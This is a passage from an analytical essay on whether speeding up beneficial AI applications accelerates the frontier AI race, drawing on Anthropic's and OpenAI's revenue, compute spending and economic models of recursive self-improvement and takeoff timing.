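How people speed up an application also matters. A benchmark gives developers a target and sometimes lets them train a model against it automatically, and Forethought acknowledges that such training may improve the model at other tasks. A clearer interface for diplomats gives developers almost nothing they can reuse. A forecasting programme could therefore be peripheral if it pays for the interface but not if it pays for the benchmark, which is a reason to classify programmes individually rather than whole applications.

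### If the market swamps the push

Investors may be about to fund an application anyway, and the next general model may do the same job better. In such cases, trying to speed up the application would barely change it, and so would probably barely affect the race. That should reassure critics, but it should also worry funders, whose money may make little difference. Vaintrob compares some of today's work to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way.

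Part of her answer is that a lead can be useful while it lasts. She imagines treaty-negotiation tools that would normally get their next big improvement in a month. If negotiators need it now, getting it a month early could matter a great deal. The next general model might then make the work redundant, but it wouldn't undo a treaty they had already signed.

Small teams can sometimes create such a lead. Vaintrob recalled an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that better prompting, extra training on specialised data and software built around a model could improve it as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute. Unfortunately, methods developed for one task sometimes improve performance on others too. Chain-of-thought prompting, Conjecture's example of a dangerous discovery, turned out to help with almost everything.

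An early start can also make later progress faster. Better vaccine research now prepares scientists for the next round, and forecasters who get good tools sooner can collect more data. Conjecture used the same reasoning to warn against small gains in AI capability, so supporters of speeding up beneficial uses have to count compounding progress in AI capability too. The effect on the race depends on who can use an application's by-products. Records of failed vaccine candidates mostly help vaccine makers, while software that runs thousands of experiments unattended could also help AI researchers.

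The most convincing answer is to choose applications that the market neglects. Forethought thinks extra effort might bring an obviously profitable application forward by only a few weeks or months, but could bring others forward by many months or years. Government officials, for example, have little money to spend on technology. Neglected applications also tend to contribute less to the race, because they bring developers little revenue. Automated safety research is an exception, since it may be neglected and still help developers build more powerful AI.

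### Why order can matter more than speed

A small speed-up can do a lot of good if it changes which of two capabilities comes first. Suppose a tool for screening DNA orders is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before a model that can design dangerous viruses to two years after it. Bringing the tool forward by a month has about a 1 in 48 chance of moving it from second to first. If it still comes second, society is exposed for a month less. On average, the speed-up removes about two weeks of exposure.

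The programme might also bring the dangerous model forward. If the tool arrives s months earlier and the model e months earlier, the tool gains s − e months on the model. If s is a month and e is an hour, the tool gains nearly the full month. But if the tool arrives a month earlier only because AI in general does, s equals e. The tool then gains no time on the model, and everyone has a month less to prepare for everything else. So a programme can improve protection while hardly speeding up the race, provided most of what it funds is useful only for the tool.

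People also have to use the tool. Vaintrob worries about adoption for many of her examples, and says officials hesitate to automate high-stakes decisions, sometimes for good reason. If DNA suppliers take two years to install a screening tool, having it ready a month early may achieve nothing.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) applies the argument to AI's effects on society as a whole. It describes a scenario in which AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in a world whose institutions are much like today's. Speeding up changes less closely tied to superintelligence, such as better ways for people to coordinate, might help avoid this scenario if there is enough time before the breakthrough. Forethought expects there will be, partly because technology rarely advances in large jumps.

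### Three applications sorted

**Treaty verification.** Some countries would accept an agreement if they could trust the others to keep it. Vaintrob imagines a state that wants to prove it isn't using its computing power for forbidden work, without revealing what it does use it for. An AI inspector that the other side trusts could examine the records, report only whether the state is complying, and then have its memory erased. Such an inspector would contribute little to AI research, and few customers would pay for it. It would even weaken the race if it made an agreement to slow AI development possible.

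A simpler version is already under discussion. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system (Fluegel, 2025). The convention dates from the 1970s, but its members have never agreed on how to verify compliance. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, AI could compare countries' annual reports with their purchases, patents and scientific publications, and flag oddities for human analysts. But 74 of the 113 countries that submitted reports kept them restricted, so a system using only public data would examine the most open countries most closely.

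A better model wouldn't persuade those countries to share more. In August 2026, negotiators still had compliance and verification on their agenda and only five days left to finish their recommendations, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The programme passes the first step easily, but most of the money spent on AI development would be wasted. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes adding a few machine-readable fields to the reporting forms and running a voluntary one-year trial, which both seem like better uses of the money.

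**Drug discovery** covers several applications. A model trained on laboratory data to predict which molecules are toxic is peripheral, because AI researchers can't do much with it. A general agent that reads the literature, plans experiments and writes its own analysis software is close to an automated researcher, so Forethought's warning about spillover applies. Commercial demand also varies, since drug companies will pay for help with profitable medicines whatever a charity does, but have little reason to study drugs that nobody can patent.

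Forethought expects experiments that depend on slow biological processes to be slower to automate, which makes early investment in them more likely to have lasting value. These experiments also limit how much AI can speed up drug development. If designing a drug took one year and testing it took eight, AI that halved the design time would bring the drug forward by only six months. A funder who worries about the race could therefore start with trials and shared laboratory data, and leave general research agents to companies. Vaintrob thinks medical AI is probably quite beneficial, but leaves it off her list because she prioritizes existential risks.

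**Coding agents** fail the first step because AI developers use them to build AI. They also don't need help. Anthropic's run rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, reportedly rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to $45 billion by about mid-May 2026 (Rosenfeld 2026, *A personal letter on transformative AI*). That covers all its products, but it shows how small a subsidy would be next to the market. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $20 million, the yearly cost of the water bill, about every four hours. A small general subsidy for coding agents would therefore do little harm, but practically no good.

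Auditing code for a waterworks uses similar models but leads to a different conclusion. Helping a town use an existing agent mostly increases adoption, and towns bring developers little revenue. Paying a developer to train a model that is better at finding bugs would improve a general skill, so a funder would have to weigh the spillover. The AI Cyber Defense Act would help towns use existing agents, so it passes this test more easily than the phrase "AI for cyber defence" might suggest.

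### Why not slow the dangerous ones instead?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up good applications because this makes fewer enemies and doesn't need everyone's agreement. Vaintrob says it would be sad to miss out on medical research for fear of engineered viruses if speeding up another technology could protect against them just as well. She compares the choice to climate policy. As she understands it, governments can both tax pollution and support clean energy, and the support has had a lot of success.

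However, something being easy to do isn't evidence that it helps. Vaintrob accepts this and says that people who don't need anyone's agreement should take more care not to speed up something dangerous. A peripheral application can also be dangerous in ways that sorting applications by their effect on AI progress would miss. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to make credible threats.

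Slowing a technology down may also be easier than it looks. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, which he compares to the locks on a house: they're worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that opponents of nuclear power stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, without a ban. He also points to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. The United States pressed it to restrict sales to China without needing a worldwide consensus.

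### Can markets do the sorting?

A charity can go through applications one at a time, but most of the money in AI comes from investors and customers with other priorities. Nielsen asks how a liberal society could get its institutions, including markets, to strongly prioritize protective technologies without giving up its values. Markets already do this well when a product harms its buyers quickly and obviously. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year, rival manufacturers soon learned to build much safer aircraft. But markets do this badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure, or spread across people who never bought the product.

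The harm from a faster capability race is of the second kind. A company that buys a coding agent will notice if it breaks the website, but has little reason to care whether the subscription helps pay for a more dangerous model. Economists would usually suggest a tax equal to the harm, and Nielsen raises the idea of a venture fund that would invest such taxes in protective technology. But somebody would have to estimate the spillover from each application, and companies would fight over every estimate. Nielsen notes that many past solutions to shared dangers came about in other ways, often through a mix of government action and open collaboration.

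Nielsen also doubts that people would agree on what to favour. Some tell him brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help humans keep up with AI. Others find them obviously offensive, because governments or companies could use them to influence people's minds. Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Treaty verification is also a kind of surveillance. Nielsen advises having independent evaluators from varied backgrounds regularly reassess each technology. Governments could do that for a few dozen large programmes, but hardly for every product companies build on a general model.

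## How revenue from AI use pays for frontier research

Of the ways that AI use could feed the race to build more powerful AI, money is the easiest to measure. People pay to use a model, investors and lenders put in more money because of that revenue, and the developer spends the total on chips. Its researchers use some of those chips to build a better model, which people then use more. Critics who say that beneficial uses finance the race rely on every one of these steps. If one step is weak, an extra customer does little for research, however much that customer pays.

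Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to file a prospectus, which describes a company's finances and risks to investors, before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has disclosed less, and Google and Meta can pay for AI research with money from their other businesses.

### From users to revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). Anthropic has grown faster than OpenAI, and its run rate reached about $81 billion by the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

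These figures make Anthropic's revenue look slightly larger relative to OpenAI's, because when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. A run rate is also a projection, not revenue already earned. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). At that pace, it would earn about $68 billion over a full year.

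Many of the businesses that pay Anthropic by usage can also cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. Businesses that pay this way supplied about 80 percent of the company's $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

### What investors and lenders add

Until recently, investors paid for much of the research. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating costs of $12.65 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting of a draft prospectus. Investors had to cover the gap of about $8 billion. Anthropic's net loss was $42 billion, but about $34 billion of that was an accounting charge, not money spent on running the business.

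OpenAI had a wider gap in dollars between revenue and costs. In 2025 it had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, according to accounts published by the journalist Ed Zitron and discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. But Anthropic spent more per dollar of revenue that year, about $2.75 compared with OpenAI's $2.60.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Both amounts are small compared with its revenue. Sacra, which analyses private firms, gives the corresponding figures for compute (computing power).

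| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $4.6bn | $7.3bn | −$8.1bn |
| 2026, second quarter | $11.6bn | about $5.6bn | +$1.0bn |
| 2026, third quarter | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | −$0.6bn |

Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, whereas a year earlier they had used $2 billion more than they brought in. Anthropic's customers now pay for most of its research as well as for their own use. In 2025, a defender of beneficial uses could still reasonably have said that investors were paying for the race and that customers contributed little.

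Investors are still contributing money, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that by October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The November share sale brought in a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Further sales raised that to about $119.5 billion before expenses, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), or roughly 1.5 times yearly revenue at October's rate. Investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic expected in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) two days before trading began.

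Lenders have been just as willing. In November 2025, Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was then below $9 billion, announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to that plan, more than five times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time.

The largest deal shows how a promise of future revenue can pay for chips. Anthropic agreed to lease computing systems for five years. A company created for the deal then borrowed $34.5 billion against that commitment to buy the systems and lease them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when Anthropic installs more of these systems, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5 percent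 interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion in a similar way to build data centres, with Google protecting the lenders.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit frontier computing in the near term. This somewhat weakens the critics' case, since a developer that can already borrow what it needs gains less from one more paying hospital. But Epoch AI also thinks that lenders are so willing to lend partly because revenue is growing fast. They lent to Anthropic because they expected it to grow, so a beneficial use could help a developer more by raising those expectations than through the fees it brings in. A celebrated medical success might do that, though a few thousand waterworks subscriptions probably wouldn't.

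### From money to chips

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Anthropic put about half of that quarter's spending into short-term capacity, paying more than it does under its long contracts, a sign that it badly needs chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, so chips are harder to buy than they used to be.

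Anthropic has already committed to most of its future spending. EconoTimes reported that its purchase commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion by November, almost all for computing, and that it expected to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. Earlier reports gave totals as low as $518 billion, but those figures came from drafts and counted fewer deals.

Even the later total, $895.4 billion in the version filed on 2 November, is inexact. It included about $213.8 billion for deals that Anthropic could end or that depended on conditions, as AdValorem notes. It also left out another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

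Anthropic can cover its near-term commitments, since it expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027 and had nearly twice that on hand before it sold any shares to the public. After that it needs to grow, because its commitments up to 2030 average more than $100 billion a year, more than it now earns. Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet them. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, quotes a similar warning that the company needs "significant" revenue growth.

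So Anthropic ordered some of its chips before earning the revenue to pay for them, and whether it can afford them depends on future customers. About 80 percent of the $518 billion in the draft prospectus was for deals that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay for regardless of how much it used, according to Dina. Revenue from any source, including hospitals and waterworks, therefore affects later research more than today's. In the short run, losing customers might even free some chips for research.

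### From chips to research

An AI developer divides its computing power between research compute, used for experiments and training, and inference compute, used to run finished models, mostly for customers. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic gave research a larger share than OpenAI did in 2025, about 60 percent, based on Epoch AI's estimates from press reports that it spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. These figures add up to slightly less than the compute bill in the draft prospectus, but the proportions are probably about right.

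Companies use very little of the research share to train the models they release. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while the rest went on experiments and other training. They also quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. So some inference compute is now research too, and the same chip could serve customers at one time and help design the next model at another.

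The important figure for critics is how much of a customer's dollar the developer keeps after paying to serve that customer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic kept about 40 cents in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn, which would leave about 85 cents if that figure covers all the costs of serving them. Anthropic also has to pay for staff, sales and everything else out of the 85 cents, and its expensive short-term computing has probably reduced that amount since. Even so, a new customer in 2026 seems to contribute much more to research than one did in 2025.

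Anthropic would probably soon spend any extra money on research. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core of the business plan. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

Other developers depend less on their customers. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was using computing power equal to about 1.6 million of Epoch AI's standard chip units, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic. Google's advertising business would support it even if nobody bought AI. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, but they are still in the race.

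But the large technology companies are running out of spare cash as well. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or earn more from AI, so revenue from AI users would matter more to them.

### Better models or more users

A developer earns more when its models improve and when more people use the models it already has. Selective acceleration adds revenue by widening use, as when a waterworks starts using a model that has been on sale for months. If a software company doubles its spending because a new model can finish a job that the last one couldn't, the extra revenue comes from better research, and the company would have paid it without a programme to encourage adoption.

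The $75 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic added to their run rate between January and August 2026 is therefore a poor measure of what adoption programmes contribute to the race, because much of that growth probably came from better models. You and Bye point to two jumps. The first was at OpenAI, which earned $28 million in 2022, most of it before ChatGPT, and passed an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. The second began around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and coding agents became good enough to do much more of programmers' work. Neither jump depended on a public campaign to persuade people to use AI.

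Adoption matters too, and it could matter more later. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. They also consider a scenario in which the two companies pass $300 billion in annual revenue in August 2027 and progress then stops completely. They think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as more people adopted the existing models. On those figures, more than two-thirds of the eventual revenue would come from adoption after August 2027.

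A programme can bring some of that revenue forward, which adds less than creating new revenue would. Suppose a hospital would have started paying $1 million a year for AI in 2029, and a subsidy persuades it to start in 2027. The developer gains $2 million in total, because from 2029 the hospital would have been paying anyway. Critics who count every beneficial user's fees as an effect of the programme therefore greatly overstate that effect. They would be right to count all of the hospital's fees if it would never have bought AI without the subsidy.

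The two kinds of revenue are also hard to separate. You and Bye wonder whether each improvement in capability starts its own wave of adoption or the market fills up. If each improvement starts a new wave, a hospital that has already trained its staff and connected its records can switch to the next model in a week, and will pay more for it sooner. The programme that helped the hospital adopt AI would then also raise what the developer earns from later research. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect, and it could change the answer for programmes that bring in many organisations at once.

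### Which uses earn the money

Coding seems to earn a lot of the revenue from AI use. Kahn names coding and accounting among the work that businesses pay Anthropic for, and You and Bye describe an explosion in revenue from coding agents. Neither source gives the share of revenue that comes from any one use.

It is much less clear how much revenue comes from medicine, science or defence. The published figures for Anthropic separate businesses from individual subscribers, but don't show how much a hospital spends on reading scans and how much on paperwork. A drug company's subscription could likewise pay for research or paperwork. The uses that advocates of selective acceleration care about are probably a small part of the total, because coding and general office work are such large markets, but this is a guess.

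Even if these uses made up only 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue, they would bring in about $4 billion a year at October's rate, as much as Epoch AI estimates the company spent on research compute in all of 2025. But most of that money would come from uses that nobody had to subsidise.

### How strong the loop is

Even if every link in the loop exists, the loop might be weak. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation group METR, and eight co-authors propose measuring the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its links. A link's elasticity is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 percent.

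Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a model 1 percent better raises the developer's revenue by 2 percent, and that 1 percent more revenue makes the next model 0.3 percent better. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. A 1 percent improvement leads to a further 0.6 percent, which leads to another 0.36 percent, and the improvements eventually add up to 2.5 percent. If the strength were more than 1, each round would be larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff.

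Because the elasticities of the links are multiplied, one weak link can also make the whole loop weak. If revenue doubled but the developer couldn't buy any more chips with it, that link would have an elasticity of zero, and so would the loop.

Cunningham and colleagues first estimate a loop without any revenue in it, in which better AI helps researchers find better algorithms and those algorithms produce better AI. Its strength is the product of three numbers:

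- The return to research is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They put it at about 1, because both have recently tripled each year.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
- The response of research effort to capability is the number nobody has measured well.

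The product exceeds 1 only if the last number exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher on the index must make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

The present figure is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. But 9 percent is an average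 over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the gain per point may be higher for the latest models.

At 9 percent, the research loop has a strength of just under 0.6, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration for now. As in the invented example, a lasting push from outside would still eventually have about two and a half times its direct effect, so the argument made by critics of beneficial uses doesn't depend on runaway progress.

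Cunningham and colleagues then add revenue. A better model earns more, and the money can buy computing power and data for training a larger model. It can also pay for more experiments and for more AI systems that do research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

L + y(t + d + x) > 1

where L is the strength of the research loop and y is the response of revenue to capability. The letters t and d stand for the response of capability to training compute and to data. The last one, x, is the response of capability to computing spent on research, which works through better algorithms. If a better model earned nothing extra, y would be zero and only the research loop would remain. Because revenue adds to L, the research loop no longer has to reach 1 by itself.

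Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet estimated this version, which needs five more elasticities. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop. They also note that developers' budgets have depended more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, so they suggest that y could instead measure how much a better model adds to a developer's whole budget, including money the developer can raise or borrow.

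A rough calculation can assume that the research loop has a strength of just under 0.6 and that revenue works only by paying for training compute, whose elasticity is also about 6.5. Revenue would then have to rise 6 to 7 percent for each point on the index to bring the total to 1. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $6.5 billion in early 2025 to $55 billion in spring 2026, roughly the period between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Spread over 16 points, that is about 14 percent a point.

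This doesn't show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun. The model assumes that developers can turn extra revenue into chips at a steady price, which is doubtful while chips are scarce, and the engineers' exaggeration probably makes the research loop look stronger than it is. Also, only revenue growth caused by better models counts towards y. Growth from wider adoption of existing models, including any that a beneficial programme adds, comes from outside the loop. The loop can magnify that growth, but the growth doesn't make the loop stronger. The total would be well above 1 if better models caused all of the growth in revenue, but still below 1 if they caused less than about half of it.

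## How much one beneficial programme changes the speed of the race

Money from AI users reaches research, but critics also need to show that one programme sends enough of it to speed up the race noticeably. Nobody has measured this, but a rough estimate is possible, and making one shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

### A billion dollars in days

Suppose a programme adds $1 billion a year to what people spend on frontier AI, fifty times the yearly cost of the water bill. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $105 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye, so the programme would add about 0.95 percent. Assume research compute rises by the same percentage.

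Converting compute into time requires a model of how research depends on compute. Gan (2026) models a "takeoff period" in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes its length, 18 months at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the model, total compute doubles every six months, and half of it goes to research that makes models more capable. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Better models also speed up research, so by the end of the period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

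Setting aside the help from better models, a developer needs the same total amount of research effort to get from start to finish, however it divides its chips. The arrival date is the moment when it has accumulated that much. With Gan's numbers, a developer that puts x percent of its compute into research takes T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

If x is 50, the right-hand side is 2.83 and T is 18. If x falls to 25, T rises only to 22.1, because the slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips. When x is near 50 percent, raising it by one percentage point ends the period about 0.11 months earlier, or a little over three days.

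The programme adds chips without changing the share of compute that goes to research. In this model only the amount of research compute matters, so 0.95 percent more of it has the same effect as raising the share from 50 to 50.48 percent. That brings the end forward by about 0.053 months, or 1.6 days.

### What the answer depends on

The same formula gives results for other sizes of programme.

| Programme | Extra research compute | Takeoff ends sooner by |
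|---|---|---|
| The water bill, $20 million a year | 0.02% | 47 minutes |
| $1 billion a year | 0.95% | 1.6 days |
| $1 billion, with three times the usual response from investors | 2.9% | 5 days |
| $10 billion a year | 9.5% | 15 days |
| $50 billion a year, or fifty programmes of $1 billion | 48% | 64 days |

The basic estimate already includes some outside money, because research compute rises as fast as revenue only if investors and lenders also put in 0.95 percent more. The third row is for a programme, such as a famous medical success, that impresses investors and lenders far more than its fees would justify.

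The length of the takeoff makes little difference to the time saved. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on how developers divide their chips, puts the effect of one percentage point at 0.07 months for a 9-month takeoff and 0.15 months for a 36-month one. The programme would then save one day or about two. However long the takeoff, the saving never exceeds two and a half days, which is the time compute takes to grow by 0.95 percent if it doubles every six months. The same limit applies if the programme starts years before the takeoff. If compute doubled only once a year, the limit would be five days.

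The estimate also assumes that the programme grows with the industry. If it stays at $1 billion while the two companies' revenue reaches $300 billion, the speed-up falls to about 14 hours. On the other hand, all the money might go to one leading developer. A billion dollars is about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's run rate in October and would bring Anthropic's own system forward by two days. The same billion could do more for a small developer, but if that developer is far behind, the money won't change when the first such system arrives.

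None of these changes raises the effect from days to months. Only a programme of tens of billions does that, and at that size the assumption about compute is hard to believe, because developers couldn't quickly get 48 percent more chips for research.

### Chips may be scarcer than cash

Even for a small programme, compute probably doesn't grow as fast as revenue. Anthropic earned more than 14 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Gan reports from the company's filing that its spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold over the same year, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. If the same relation held for small changes, 1 percent more revenue would go with roughly half a percent more compute, and the programme would save 0.8 days. One company's best year is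 weak evidence that it does, but it suggests a smaller effect.

Chips are scarce, but a leading developer with more money can still outbid other users for some of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI included, the total was probably less than half. The rest runs things like weaker language models, image generators and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

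Higher chip prices will reduce how much computing power the programme's money buys. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. If half of the programme's money went on higher prices, it would buy half as many chips. Some deals also only move chips between frontier developers, without increasing their total supply. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That deal may still speed up the leader.

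Serving the people the programme helps also takes chips. In Gan's standard case, developers use 45 percent of their compute to serve customers, 50 percent to make models more capable and 5 percent for safety. If the programme increases the work of serving customers by 0.95 percent, that work needs another 0.43 percentage points of total compute. If there are no new chips and all of that compute comes from capability research, the takeoff ends about 1.5 days later. A chip shortage that lasted throughout the takeoff could therefore turn the estimated speed-up into a delay. Free credit, such as the $1 billion that OpenAI is giving to defenders, is even more likely to slow research at first, since it uses chips without bringing in fees.

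Anthropic probably wouldn't let customers take much compute from research, though. Its filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and the company as "first and foremost a research lab". At most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, according to Gan, who infers that the company turns down business to keep chips for research. If so, a new hospital would mostly replace another customer. Research would lose no chips, and Anthropic would gain only the amount the hospital paid beyond what the other customer would have paid.

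Customers can also switch between developers. If $600 million of the programme's $1 billion came from organisations that would otherwise have bought another frontier model, the programme would add only $400 million to the industry's revenue and save about 15 hours. There is little sign that switching explains the industry's growth so far. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with a run rate above $65 billion. That leaves OpenAI with about $40 billion of the combined $105 billion, roughly twice what it had in January. But a programme that pays organisations to use AI will attract many that were already using it, so it could involve far more switching than the market as a whole.

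### How the effect could be larger

Gan's formula takes the growth of compute as given. But companies decide how many data centres to build partly based on how fast people adopt AI, so a programme could change that growth. Epoch AI projected in June that the largest cloud companies would make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The programme's $1 billion is about 0.13% of the 2026 figure.

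Suppose the programme nevertheless persuaded companies to add enough chips that compute grew 1 percent faster, doubling every 5.94 months instead of every six. In Gan's model, an 18-month takeoff would then end another two days sooner. The effect is small because faster growth takes time to add up, so it would be larger if powerful AI were many years away.

Adoption may matter more in a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and they can't do that forever. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double to 40 percent in about two and a half years and reach around 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips.

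To keep compute growing fourfold a year at that point, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. The continuation of this kind of scaling could then depend on whether hospitals, factories and government offices find AI useful. This seems to be the most serious reason to think the estimate is too low, but it applies to adoption across the whole economy, and one programme would still be a small part of that.

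Many programmes together could account for a large part of the race's speed. Conjecture warns that small accelerations add up, and here they do, though to a bit less than the sum of their separate effects. Fifty programmes of $1 billion each would bring the end of the race forward by 64 days rather than 80, because each addition to research compute helps less than the one before.

### The drop in the ocean

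Supporters can conclude from these numbers that one programme has a negligible effect on the speed of the race. That is often reasonable for someone deciding about a single programme. A member of Congress voting on the water bill, for example, is choosing between giving the world 47 more minutes to prepare and better protecting many small towns, and most people would choose to protect the towns.

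But an effect too small to detect still isn't zero. Under Gan's harshest assumptions, a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and arriving a month sooner adds about two percentage points. The 1.6 days would then add about one chance in 900, or about one in 1,500 in Gan's milder case, which starts from 25 percent. The water bill's 47 minutes would add about one in 45,000 in the harsher case. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would equal nearly 180,000 expected deaths, a large harm to weigh against the benefit of safer pumps.

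Gan presents these as illustrations, not as estimates of the real risk. The calculation also assumes that research gets its full share of the money, which is doubtful because chips are scarce. Still, it shows why "it's only 47 minutes" won't persuade somebody who thinks a takeoff is that dangerous. They would have to be convinced that the benefits are larger or that the true figure is closer to zero.

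The argument also fails when people apply it to only one side of the comparison. Cutting the water bill to a tenth of its size would cut its effect on the race to about a tenth, but it would also reach about a tenth as many towns. If the full programme does more harm than good, the small one probably does too. Spending the money better can make a difference. For example, a programme that starts with the most vulnerable pumps gets more protection for each minute of preparation lost.

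A government choosing a rule for approving programmes should judge their effects together. If it approves every programme whose own effect is negligible, it may approve fifty of them and bring powerful AI two months closer without ever deciding to. It still has to compare the combined harm with the combined benefit, which critics sometimes leave out, because fifty programmes also protect far more people than one does.

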